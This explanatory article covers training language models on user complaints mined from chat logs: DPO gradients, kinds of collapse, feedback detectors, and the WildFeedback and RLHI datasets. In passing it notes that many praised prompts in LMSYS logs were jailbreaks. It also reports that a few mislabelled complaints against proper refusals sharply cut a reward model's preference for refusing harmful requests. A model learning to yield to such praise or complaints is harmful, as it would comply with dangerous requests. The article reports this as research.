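# Training language models on user dissatisfaction, and whether it narrows their responses

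## How preference training works, and what changes when users supply the signal

Preference training comes late in a language model's development, when the model can already write fluent text. It aims to make the model favour the answers that people like better. Developers usually train on a large set of comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same request and marks one as better. They have mostly paid people to make these comparisons. Users of a deployed model are a cheaper source of feedback, because they correct the model, rephrase their requests and complain without being paid.

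Suppose a tenant pastes a long email from a landlord into a chatbot and asks for a summary in three bullet points. The chatbot returns two dense paragraphs, and the tenant replies, "I asked for three bullet points." The reply shows that the answer failed and why, even though it isn't a rating. A researcher who finds the exchange in a log can turn it into a preference pair, which is a prompt with two answers, one chosen and one rejected. The prompt is the email and the tenant's request, the rejected answer is the two paragraphs, and the chosen answer is a summary in three bullet points.

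The log contains the failed answer, but it has a good one to serve as the chosen answer only if the chatbot got the summary right on its next attempt. Otherwise a person or a model has to write one, and methods differ considerably in which model they use. The complaint can also be wrong. If the tenant had in fact forgotten to mention bullet points, the pair would train the model to guess at a preference the prompt doesn't state.

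### Curated comparisons, reward models and RLHF

Curated preference data are comparisons that developers collect for training, under written guidelines, from paid annotators or a judging model. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through a screening test, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. A contractor ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, even though they had been screened and given the same instructions.

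Procedures have since become stricter. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,400 annotators for 40,476 comparisons and had three to five people judge each one. They kept the three closest judgements and discarded the comparison if even those were far apart. Agreement in the finished dataset is very high (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), partly because of this filtering, as they acknowledge.

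A model can replace human annotators as the judge of answers. To build the UltraFeedback dataset, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered 63,967 prompts, obtained four answers to each from a pool of 17 models, and had GPT-4 score every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. GPT-4 was one of the 17 models, so it sometimes scored its own answers, and Wang and colleagues point out that it is known to favour them.

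A reward model turns comparisons into a score. It is a language model with an altered last layer, which outputs a single number r(x, y) for an answer y to a prompt x. Developers train it so that the difference between two answers' numbers predicts which of them people prefer:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 0.5 probability of being preferred. As the gap between their scores widens, the probability for the higher-scoring answer approaches 1. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model.

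In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to raise the scores. Unchecked, the language model would drift towards whatever odd text the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract from the score a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model as it stood at the start. The penalty is a setting β multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) mention in passing, in *Direct Preference Optimization*, that the penalty also helps to keep the model's answers varied.

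### What users reveal

Annotators usually judge responses to prompts they did not write. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor who sees only the prompt may misread what its author wanted. Users know what they wanted from their own prompts, which gives them an advantage over annotators here.

Users give feedback explicitly or implicitly. Explicit feedback is a deliberate rating, such as a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a choice between two answers. It is easy to interpret but rare. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of users willing to give it at 1 to 3%, a rough figure that appears to come from a company blog. The paper adds that those who do rate often hold extreme opinions. Implicit feedback is what a user's next message or action reveals about the previous answer without any request for a rating, as with the tenant's complaint or a rephrased question.

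To use implicit feedback, a person or, more often, another language model has to read the user's message and decide whether it is a dissatisfaction signal (DSAT), a satisfaction signal (SAT) or neither. "Make it shorter" may be a complaint about length, or the next step in work that is going well. Logged complaints also lack the safeguards of curated data, because each is the judgement of one person who had no guidelines and saw one answer, and there are no other judgements to compare it with. Many users do not react in words, and a user who leaves in silence may be content or may have given up.

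Two public collections of conversations supply most of the raw material for open research:

- **WildChat.** Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chatbots to people who agreed to share their conversations, and released about 1.04 million of them, dating from April 2023 to May 2024. About 41% have more than one turn, and only those can contain a written reaction. A larger release runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, a 2026 study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, leaves out everything from September 2024 onwards because huge spikes of non-conversational traffic distort the later months (*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) treats its user-level results from WildChat with caution even so).
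- **LMSYS-Chat-1M.** Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, collected a million conversations with 25 models between April and August 2023, without preference labels. Many of the users had come to a website for comparing chatbots, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) accordingly treats the conversations as evaluation sessions, in which people probe the models. A complaint there may be part of a test.

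Nearly half of the LMSYS conversations are with one open model, Vicuna-13B, which was weak even by 2023 standards. Both collections therefore contain complaints about old models, and current models may no longer make the same mistakes.

The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over answers. An answer is on-policy if the current policy generated it, and off-policy if it came from another model or an earlier version. The answers that a reward model scores during RLHF are on-policy. The tenant's two paragraphs are off-policy for nearly anyone who would train on them, because the chatbot's maker has probably updated it since, and a researcher using a public log is training a different model. Lowering the probability of an answer that the policy would hardly ever generate may do little to change the answers it does generate. But a bad off-policy answer stays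 recognisably different from the policy's own answers as they improve, and DRIFT, a method that pairs answers users complained about with fresh on-policy ones, relies on this difference.

### The DPO loss and its gradient

Much of the research on user dissatisfaction trains with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the RLHF objective, reward minus penalty, and solved it for the best possible policy π*. The solution ties the reward to the policy's own probabilities:

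r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Here π*(y|x) is the probability that the best policy gives to answer y after prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under the reference model, and Z(x) is a normalising sum over all possible answers. Computing Z(x) is impractical, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels.

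Now replace π* with the policy π_θ, where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, and write y⁺ for the chosen answer and y⁻ for the rejected one. The implicit reward margin of the pair is

s = β ( log( π_θ(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − log( π_θ(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) )

and the DPO loss is

L = −E[ log σ(s) ]

where E is the average over all the pairs in the dataset and log is the natural logarithm. The margin s measures how far the policy has moved towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one since it left the reference model. The setting β, carried over from the RLHF penalty, controls how tightly training ties the policy to the reference; Rafailov and colleagues use 0.1 by default.

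Training changes θ a little at a time, in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient, written ∇_θ, gives the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. For the loss of one pair, ℓ = −log σ(s), the derivative with respect to s is −σ(−s). The reference model is frozen, so its terms contribute nothing, and the chain rule gives

∇_θ ℓ = −β σ(−s) ( ∇_θ log π_θ(y⁺|x) − ∇_θ log π_θ(y⁻|x) )

A training step goes against the gradient, which removes the minus sign. So apart from β and the step size, each pair's update is σ(−s) times the difference between two log-probability gradients. That difference points the update towards the bullet points and away from the paragraphs, and σ(−s) scales it.

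At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so s = 0 for every pair and the factor is 0.5, however good or bad the two answers are. The factor falls to 0.12 at s = 2 and to 0.007 at s = 5, about a seventy-fifth of its initial value. Modest changes in the model are enough to produce these margins. If β is 0.1 and both answers are 200 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), s reaches 2 when the probability of each token rises by 5% in the chosen answer and falls by 5% in the rejected one. It reaches 5 when those changes are about 12.5%.

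This fading is deliberate. Once the policy separates a pair well, it has little left to learn from that pair, so the weight shifts to pairs that it still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without the weighting can severely degrade the model's output. Their example summaries end with the word "when" repeated dozens of times.

The same weighting makes training sensitive to mislabelled pairs. Suppose a complaint was mistaken, so the better answer in the pair is marked as rejected. The correctly labelled pairs around it push the policy the other way, and the mislabelled pair's margin may fall to, say, −2. Its factor is then 0.88, about seven times that of a correct pair at s = 2. Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024) describe this sensitivity in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* and propose shrinking the updates from doubtful pairs. They tested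 this only on GPT-2 Medium, a very small model, but the problem follows from the formula, and it should concern anyone who trains on unchecked complaints.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers, so the policy can lower it by making both less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. Houliston and colleagues cite earlier work that found this when the two texts are nearly the same.

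### Three failures that go by the name of collapse

Researchers use "collapse" for at least three different failures in preference training, and evidence about one is often mistaken for evidence about another. Rafailov and colleagues use "mode-collapse" to describe a policy settling on single high-reward answers. The DRIFT paper uses nearly the same phrase when discussing a curve of falling benchmark scores.

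**Gradient degeneration** happens when the average training update fades towards zero or towards an uninformative direction. This can happen because s grows large on every pair, but it can also happen when the factor σ(−s) is not small. Suppose the policy has learned to give the tenant three bullet points every time, and both answers in each new pair come from this policy. The two lists now differ by a word or so, and which one is chosen is close to random. Each update may be sizeable, but half the pairs push towards one wording and half push back, so the average is close to zero. Wang and colleagues describe a similar drift in methods where a model scores its own answers, with chosen and rejected answers improving together until they differ too little to learn from.

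**Narrowing of responses** is a loss of variety in the acceptable answers that a model gives to the same prompt. The individual answers may all still be good. A strong gradient that always favours the same answer will cause narrowing faster than a weak one. In an example from the DRIFT paper, the team sampled 128 answers from each of three trained models to a prompt asking for a research paper on carnivorous plants, then mapped the answers by meaning. Two of the models were trained with rival methods, SPIN and iterative DPO (IterDPO). SPIN uses fixed good answers as chosen and the model's own as rejected, while IterDPO draws both from the current model. The answers from these two models were concentrated in a small part of the region where high-scoring answers lay. This example covers only one prompt, which was picked as an illustration.

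**Performance collapse** is a sharp fall in task success during training. Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback with SPIN. Its score on the WildBench benchmark fell from 48.66 to 35.10 after one round and to 25.93 after two. The gradient is very unlikely to have vanished during those rounds, since training made the model much worse. The score doesn't measure whether the model's answers also became more alike.

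### The benchmarks

*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) tests models on 1,024 difficult requests from real users, taken from the WildChat project. A judging model grades each answer using a checklist written for that task. One of the benchmark's two measures scores each answer on its own, and the other compares it with the answers of three baseline models. A model trained on WildChat complaints is tested here on familiar kinds of requests, because they come from the same pool of users. However, Zhao and colleagues kept 14,743 conversations out of WildChat's public release to keep the test tasks out of training data.

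AlpacaEval 2 has 805 single-turn tasks, some of them very easy, such as "What is the capital of Australia?" Its main measure is the win rate, the share of tasks on which a judging model prefers the tested model's answer to a fixed comparison model's. Judging models tend to favour long answers, so the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, a statistical estimate that removes the effect of length. If the plain win rate rises but the length-controlled rate does not, the most likely explanation is that the answers have grown longer.

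MT-Bench is older and smaller, with 80 hand-written tasks of two turns each. GPT-4 marks the responses out of 10. Zhao and colleagues recorded an average of 8.99 for GPT-4, which leaves little room for higher scores.

All three benchmarks normally grade one answer per task. A model that gave the tenant the same excellent summary a hundred times would score as well as one that could write it in a hundred different ways, so a model's responses can narrow a lot before it shows in any of these scores.

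## What conversation logs show about dissatisfied users

Neither WildChat nor LMSYS-Chat-1M marks which messages are complaints, so researchers usually label a sample by hand and use a language model to label the rest. Their estimates of how often users react vary widely, even for the same log.

### Five kinds of reaction

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) divides users' reactions into four negative types and one positive type, and several later studies use the same division. One of the three researchers read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Of these, 223 were in English and not offensive, and they contained 101 reactions. The invented examples below show what the tenant with the landlord's email might write for each type.

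| Type | What the user does | Example | Cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat or rephrase | Makes the same request again, ignoring the answer | "Summarise this email as a list of three points." | 37 |
| Make aware with correction | Says the answer is wrong and what to change | "No, I wanted three bullet points." | 18 |
| Make aware without correction | Says only that the answer is wrong | "That's incorrect." | 13 |
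| Ask for clarification | Asks for something the answer should have included | "And when does the new rent start?" | 24 |
| Positive feedback | Confirms that the answer was good | "Thank you!" | 9 |

Of the ways users express dissatisfaction, corrections are the most useful for training because they show what a better answer would contain. A reply like "That's incorrect" only marks the answer as bad. When a user rephrases a request, the log may contain two answers to nearly the same prompt, and if the later one is better, they form a ready-made preference pair.

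Requests for clarification are the hardest to classify because they can be difficult to distinguish from ordinary follow-up questions. They suggest that the answer was on the right track but left something out. One user told a model "I am interested to know how you work", got a general description, and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The model that searched the logs for feedback flagged this question as feedback, but the human reader considered it a new request.

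In all five types of feedback, the user writes something that refers back to the answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues deliberately left out users who move on to the next task without commenting on the answer.

### How often users react

Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimate that about 30% of conversations contain feedback. In their sample, 77 of 223 conversations did, which is 35%, or 26% if the discarded conversations are included in the total. The estimate covers only multi-turn conversations, and only 334,319 of the million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M were long enough for their method, so the share across the whole collection is closer to 10%.

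Don-Yehiya and colleagues also compared their sample with 100 conversations from a 2019 chatbot, which contained 48 chatbot errors but only 11 user reactions. They suggest that people now expect more of chatbots and talk to them more as they would to a person. But many LMSYS users had come to test models, which could also explain why they reacted more often.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations more thoroughly, 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat. They assigned one of six labels (the five types or "no feedback") to every user message after the first. Feedback, nearly all of it negative, was much more common than the 30% figure suggests, and it became more common as conversations went on. In the LMSYS conversations, 43 of 74 second messages contained feedback, compared with 24 of 25 messages from the fifth onwards. The corresponding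 counts in WildChat were 30 of 34 and 85 of 86.

The LMSYS figures are inflated because they come from conversations in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback. The rise as conversations go on can be explained without growing irritation. A user who gets a good answer straight away has little reason to write a fifth message, so long conversations are disproportionately those in which something still needs fixing.

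By Liu and colleagues' labels, about 92% of the follow-up messages in a random sample of WildChat conversations contained feedback. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) found far less in *WILDREWARD*. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, and it labelled 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive.

Part of the gap comes from differing definitions. When Peng and colleagues checked 200 cases by hand, about 14% of the neutral messages were follow-up questions related to the previous answer, which a generous reader could count as requests for clarification. Including them would raise the total only to about 30%. The rest of the gap must come from how readily Liu and colleagues saw feedback in a message, or from chance in a sample of 34 conversations. Peng and colleagues' figure is the safer guide for planning a training set because it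 uses far more conversations and a stricter reading.

### How well people and models recognise a complaint

Researchers usually measure agreement between two readers with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when the readers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. In Liu and colleagues' study, two of the researchers independently labelled about 54 conversations. Their kappa was 0.70 for whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 for whether the feedback was positive, negative or absent, and 0.60 for all six labels. Don-Yehiya and colleagues got a kappa of 0.65 for the presence of feedback in 68 conversations.

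People agree much less about whether the user's task was completed. For *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, two researchers judged whether the task in each of 300 WildChat conversations was completed, partly completed or not completed. They gave the same verdict 62% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.25. GPT-4o-mini's kappa was 0.29 with one researcher and 0.12 with the other. The sample had equal numbers of conversations from each of the model's three verdicts, which made it harder to judge than a typical sample. Even so, the researchers concluded that the model's verdicts mostly reflected whether the task was concrete enough to be completed at all.

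A detector's precision is the share of the passages it flags that are feedback, and its recall is the share of all feedback that it finds. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used the open model Mixtral-8x7B, which flagged 134 passages in their hand-labelled sample. Only 58 were correct, so its precision was 43%. Its recall was 58%. They then ran it on all of LMSYS-Chat-1M and extracted 173,859 pieces of feedback. At the same precision, around 99,000 of these would be mistakes, although many of the mistakes in the sample were debatable, like the question about the user's own computer.

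Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini entire conversations and a prompt with worked examples. It chose the correct one of six labels 49% of the time, up from 22% with Don-Yehiya and colleagues' prompt. Its precision in detecting feedback of any kind was 61%, and its recall was 36%. Recall rose to 69% when they gave it only short excerpts that always ended in feedback, so the length of the conversations seems to be part of the difficulty.

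These results are even weaker than they look. By Liu and colleagues' turn-by-turn counts, about 83% of the follow-up messages contained feedback, so a program that flagged every message would have had a precision of 83%. Either GPT-4o-mini had lower precision than that, or messages were counted differently in the two sets of figures.

Newer detectors seem more accurate when researchers check the labels by hand. Peng and colleagues found that most of gpt-oss-120b's positive and negative labels were right in their sample of 200. To build their training data, they also told the model to choose "neutral" whenever the evidence was weak. This is sensible for training because missing a complaint loses only one example, while a false complaint can teach the model being trained to avoid an answer that the user liked.

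All these tests compare a detector's judgements with those of onlookers. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) compares detectors' judgements with those of the users. It uses 107 English ChatGPT dialogues in which the users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8% followed such an answer, and the detectors had to identify these messages. They were scored by the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. Random guessing scores 17.8%.

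GPT-5.1 scored about 26% from the user's message alone. Its score fell to about 20% when it also saw the answer that the user was reacting to, perhaps because it misclassified changes of topic as complaints. The best scores, about 33%, came from much simpler tools. One was BERT-small, a small language model the team trained for the task. Another was a program that looks for unusual messages and read each message together with the user's previous one. In one dialogue, a user asked for an Instagram bio for a watch shop, received one, and typed "SHORTER". The change from the earlier request is more informative than the word alone.

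BERT-small scored 33% when given the user's message and 32% when given only the chatbot's answer, so the user's words hardly helped it. The dataset is small and scores vary between test runs, but a large improvement seems unlikely. The labels record how users felt about an answer, and many dissatisfied users don't show it in their next message.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found much the same in Chinese conversations in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*. Ninety users rated 6,474 answers from 1 to 5 while planning recipes, gifts, trips or courses of study, and a rating of 3 or below counted as dissatisfaction. A general judging model using a satisfaction rubric identified dissatisfied turns with an F1 score of 0.30. (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.) A model that also had a summary of the user's earlier ratings reached 0.37, without access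 to the user's next message. The summary helped because people differ in what they tolerate, but even this detector was far from reliable.

Sessions with agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, leave more evidence of dissatisfaction than chats do. The detector in *TRACE* (2026) checks the complete record of an agent's session for thumbs-down ratings, tool errors and abandonment, as well as repetition, negative sentiment and attempts by the user to repair a misunderstanding. Abandonment is one of the few signs that a silent user can leave, but it is ambiguous.

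### How SPUR labelled the WildFeedback data

The best-known training set built from complaints, WildFeedback, relies on a method called SPUR (Supervised Prompting for User satisfaction Rubrics), which Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, developed for chatbots such as Bing Copilot. It uses the few conversations that have explicit ratings to learn how to read the many that have none. Biyani, Bajpai and colleagues (2024), in *RUBICON*, who built on the method, describe three steps:

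1. **Extraction.** A language model reads conversations that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each one it writes down the main reasons why the user seemed satisfied or dissatisfied.
2. **Summary.** The model condenses these reasons, batch by batch, into a short list of general criteria, or rubrics. There is one list for satisfaction and another for dissatisfaction.
3. **Scoring.** The model reads new, unrated conversations and scores them against each rubric.

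The overall score is satisfaction minus dissatisfaction. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025), a study of experts' and beginners' conversations with AI, gives its range as −100 to 100. A developer can look up which rubrics produced a score, which is harder with a trained classifier.

Biyani and colleagues note that SPUR is likely to work less well when users give no sign of how they feel. They tested it on 100 conversations in which developers asked a coding assistant for help with debugging. Rubrics written for debugging separated the good conversations from the bad about nine times as widely as SPUR's did, even when SPUR had learned from the same conversations. SPUR's rubrics also come from users who click thumbs up or thumbs down, a small minority who may express themselves differently from everyone else.

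Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, adapted the rubrics for WildChat. They used nine signs of dissatisfaction:

- anger or frustration
- a request for revision
- a factual error that the user points out
- an unrealistic expectation
- no response to the chatbot's questions
- a complaint that the chatbot ignored the request
- a complaint that quality has declined
- too little detail
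- a mismatch of style

The definition of the last one gives bullet points versus paragraphs as an example, so it would cover the tenant's complaint. The nine signs of satisfaction include thanks and praise, and subtler ones such as joking with the chatbot, following its advice or sharing personal details. GPT-4 read each conversation and gave every user message all the labels that applied.

To check GPT-4's labels, Shi and colleagues had four annotators label 50 conversations containing more than 500 messages. The annotators' kappa was 0.70 for satisfaction but only 0.54 for dissatisfaction. They then settled their disagreements, and the researchers tested GPT-4 against the agreed labels. Its precision on dissatisfaction was 83% and its recall 48%. The complaints that enter the dataset are therefore mostly genuine, but GPT-4 misses about half of those in the log. This is harmless for training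 only if the missed complaints resemble the ones it catches, and quiet or indirect complaints are probably the easiest to miss.

Half of the annotators' dissatisfaction labels were for revision requests, 19% for factual errors, 10% for open frustration, 7% for style and 6% for insufficient detail. Shi and colleagues' definition of a revision request doesn't distinguish complaints from requests that continue work that is going well.

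In the version of the dataset that Wang and colleagues used for the DRIFT paper, 10,632 of 88,920 conversations (11.96%) contained dissatisfaction and 4,478 (5.04%) contained satisfaction. Shi and colleagues start from 148,715 multi-turn conversations and find dissatisfaction in 9% and satisfaction in 4%. In both counts, dissatisfied conversations outnumber satisfied ones by more than two to one.

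The ratio of negative to positive feedback depends heavily on what counts as satisfaction. Peng and colleagues, who looked for explicit approval, found about 17 negative messages for every positive one, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found about 15 in LMSYS-Chat-1M. SPUR, which uses a wider list of positive signs, identifies more satisfied users. Complaints are more common than positive feedback under all of these definitions because, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out, users may get a better answer by correcting the model but gain nothing by thanking it.

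In 491 of the conversations in the DRIFT paper (0.55%), the user complained about an answer and was then satisfied with a revised one. These make up less than 5% of the conversations with a complaint. Only these conversations contain a full preference pair, in which the same person rejects one answer and approves another.

### Who praises and who complains

Users rarely praise a model, and some of their praise rewards the wrong behaviour. Liu and colleagues used Perspective API, a tool that rates text for toxicity, to score 1,000 user messages that had led to praise, 1,000 that had led to complaints and 1,000 random ones from each log. In both logs, the messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. The researchers read the messages and found that users tended to praise a model for answering an improper request instead of refusing it.

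Praise doesn't always mean that an answer was good, since some users say thanks out of politeness after an answer that failed. The problem is worse in LMSYS-Chat-1M, where the prompts that led to praise were of the lowest quality. Many were jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model into breaking its safety rules, and the users praised the model to encourage it to continue. In WildChat, the prompts that led to praise were of the highest quality, which suggests that users were thanking the model for good answers to demanding requests. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would get different results from the two logs.

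Complaints can also mislead, because users sometimes object when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request, and a detector will record the refusal as a bad answer. Such cases are rare. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up about 2.5% of answers in LMSYS-Chat-1M and under 1% in WildChat, and that they were no more common among answers that drew complaints than among other answers. Peng and colleagues had to correct only about 572 labels for this reason in a dataset of 186,000.

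When Peng and colleagues left those few labels uncorrected, however, their reward model's accuracy at preferring a proper refusal to a harmful answer fell from 90% to 29%. A few errors can do a lot of damage if they all push the model in the same direction, so a low overall error rate is weak evidence that a set of complaints is safe to train on.

Many complaints are sincere and correctly identified but apply only to the person who made them. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and, after receiving one, says it should be vegan. The recipe was a good answer to the original question, and training a model to avoid it would teach the model to give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta.

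Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether each complaint extracted from real conversations should apply to all future users who ask the same thing, and 47.9% passed. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of 165 judgments, so the proportion is probably about right. Liu and colleagues call user feedback a noisy learning signal. Don-Yehiya and colleagues disagree that this is true in general, because the complaints that passed their filter helped models repair their answers. Both positions can be right if filtering accounts for much of that improvement. WildFeedback's rubrics contain no such test, and its complaints probably include many that would fail it.

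### Complaints compared with curated data

Users complain in the middle of actual work, so their complaints come with more context than most curated comparisons have. Prompts in WildFeedback include the conversation so far, which makes them about 929 tokens long, compared with 159 in UltraFeedback. But a user who complains has judged only one answer, and the log seldom contains an approved alternative.

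| | Curated preference data | Dissatisfaction data from logs |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Paid annotators or a judging model, under written guidelines | The user who wrote the prompt, without guidelines; a model then interprets the reaction |
| What is compared | Two or more answers to the same prompt | Usually nothing, since the user reacts to one answer |
| Coverage | Prompts that the developers select, often short | Whatever people ask, including long conversations, but only where they react in words |
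| Cost | Pay for annotators or computing for a judging model, for every comparison | No pay for users, but a model has to read every conversation, and most contain no complaint |
| Noise | Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed about 73% of the time | GPT-4's complaint labels were 83% correct and missed half of all complaints (Shi and colleagues); about half of complaints in another sample were personal (Don-Yehiya and colleagues) |
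| What is missing | Certainty about what the author of the prompt wanted | An approved answer, a second opinion and the views of silent users |

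## Experiments that rewrite the failed answer or learn a score from reactions

Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, built a small-talk bot that estimated after each message how satisfied the other person was. When the estimate fell below 0.5, the bot apologised and asked what it should have said instead. It trained on the answers, and also on what people wrote when the conversation seemed to be going well. The bot picked its replies from a list, so the team measured how often it picked the right one out of 20. The new data raised accuracy from 30.3% to 39.7% for a bot that started with 20,000 examples of human conversation, and from 44.7% to 46.3% for one that started with 131,000. Training on the bot's own replies lowered accuracy from 44.7% to 40.4%, even when the team kept only those that seemed to have pleased people. The users were paid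 crowdworkers, who may be more willing than ordinary users to correct a bot that has just annoyed them.

The chatbots in today's public logs did not ask users what a better answer would have been, so a complaint gives researchers only the rejected half of a preference pair. Researchers can either have a model write the chosen half, using the complaint as a guide, or do without pairs from users and train a reward model to predict how users react to single answers.

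### WildFeedback: a stronger model writes the chosen answer

Shi and colleagues built the WildFeedback dataset from WildChat. Once GPT-4 had labelled the complaints, they turned each one into a pair:

1. GPT-4 reads the conversation and writes down the user's preferences in full sentences. For the tenant with the landlord's email, it might write, "The user wants the summary as three bullet points."
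2. The conversation up to the failed answer becomes the prompt.
3. The failed answer becomes the rejected answer.
4. GPT-4 answers the prompt again, this time with the preferences as an instruction, and its new answer becomes the chosen one. Some users want harmful things, so GPT-4 also gets an instruction to keep the response safe.

The preferences are not part of the training prompt, so the model has to learn to satisfy them without seeing them.

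In the on-policy version of the dataset, the model being trained writes both answers, one with the user's preferences in view and one without. The pair therefore excludes the answer that annoyed the user, and the complaint influences it only through GPT-4's summary. Small models often failed to use the summary. In a sample of 500 pairs, over 70% of GPT-4's chosen answers fitted the user's preferences better than the rejected ones did, but only about 50% of the small models' did. Shi and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 check every on-policy pair against the preferences and discarded those that failed. This left between 9,194 and 11,509 pairs for each model, compared with 20,281 in the GPT-4 version.

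They then trained three small open models, first to imitate the chosen answers and then with DPO on the pairs. For comparison, they trained the same models on UltraFeedback prompts. GPT-4 or the model itself wrote new answers to these prompts, and GPT-4 chose the better one. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent.

| Model | Before training | WildFeedback, GPT-4's answers | UltraFeedback, GPT-4's answers | WildFeedback, own answers | UltraFeedback, own answers |
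|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 32.5 | 29.0 | 27.2 |
| Llama 3 | 22.9 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 30.1 | 28.8 |
| Qwen 2 | 28.7 | 39.4 | 40.6 | 42.6 | 38.3 |

Models trained on WildFeedback score higher in five of the six comparisons, by 1.3 to 4.3 points. Training on UltraFeedback, which contains no complaints, produces most of the same improvement over the untrained models. The small remaining advantage may also have nothing to do with complaints, because WildFeedback's prompts are real conversations and much longer. A cleaner test, which Shi and colleagues did not run, would use the same WildChat prompts with new answers that ignore the complaint.

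They also tested the models on 540 held-out WildChat tasks, chosen because the users' preferences were typical. With GPT-4 as the judge, Llama 3 trained on WildFeedback beat Llama 3 trained on UltraFeedback 45.5% of the time and lost 38.8%. When GPT-4 also had the user's preferences as a checklist, the win rate rose to 50.8%. The checklists come from the same procedure that shaped the training answers, so the higher figure partly measures how well the model learned GPT-4's way of summarising complaints. With a checklist, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 57% of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another 63% of the time.

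Early in the project, the models could no longer write sensible text after a few dozen steps of imitation training. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, came from an earlier project and was too high for models that had already been through preference training. The failure is therefore not evidence that complaints are dangerous training data. Shi and colleagues cut the rate to a quarter and continued.

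WildFeedback needs no annotators to compare answers, but it uses GPT-4 at every stage. GPT-4 identifies the complaint, interprets it, writes or checks the chosen answer and judges the result. A company whose own model is already the strongest available has no stronger model to do this. It could still use the on-policy version and filter the answers with its own model, but the experiments don't show how well that would work.

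### RLHI: the model revises its own answers

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) did not use a stronger model to rewrite the failed answers. Its method, RLHI (reinforcement learning from human interaction), first has GPT-4o sort users' follow-up messages in WildChat into four classes. The percentages are shares of all user messages, and the other 27% are opening requests.

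- **New requests (40.4%)** change the subject or the task.
- **Re-attempts with feedback (26.5%)** return to the same task and add something. A user who had received 20 themes for a summer camp wrote "give me 20 more make them creative".
- **Re-attempts without feedback (4.8%)** repeat the request. The same user later wrote "give me 20 more".
- **Positive feedback (1.3%)** is thanks or praise.

Only re-attempts with feedback lead to rewrites, and this category is loose. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, a user asks what wearing a hood signifies in a fictional world, gets an answer, and then asks how different social classes there see it. Nothing suggests that the first answer was bad. GPT-4o compared only the user's two requests, without the answer between them, so it could not check whether that answer had failed.

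To avoid training on the output of OpenAI's models, Jin and colleagues removed ChatGPT's answers from the logs. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model they were going to train, wrote replacements to fit the surrounding messages. Where the user had been dissatisfied, Llama then revised its replacement using the user's follow-up. The revision became the chosen answer and Llama's first version the rejected one. The users had never seen these rejected answers, because their follow-ups were reactions to ChatGPT's.

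RLHI also gives each user a persona, a list of up to five preferences that a language model infers from the user's past messages. DPO training adds the persona p to the prompt, so the implicit reward margin uses π_θ(y|x, p) instead of π_θ(y|x), and the reference model's probabilities are also conditioned on p. If the tenant's persona includes a preference for bullet points, the model can learn to give bullet points to users with similar personas instead of to everyone.

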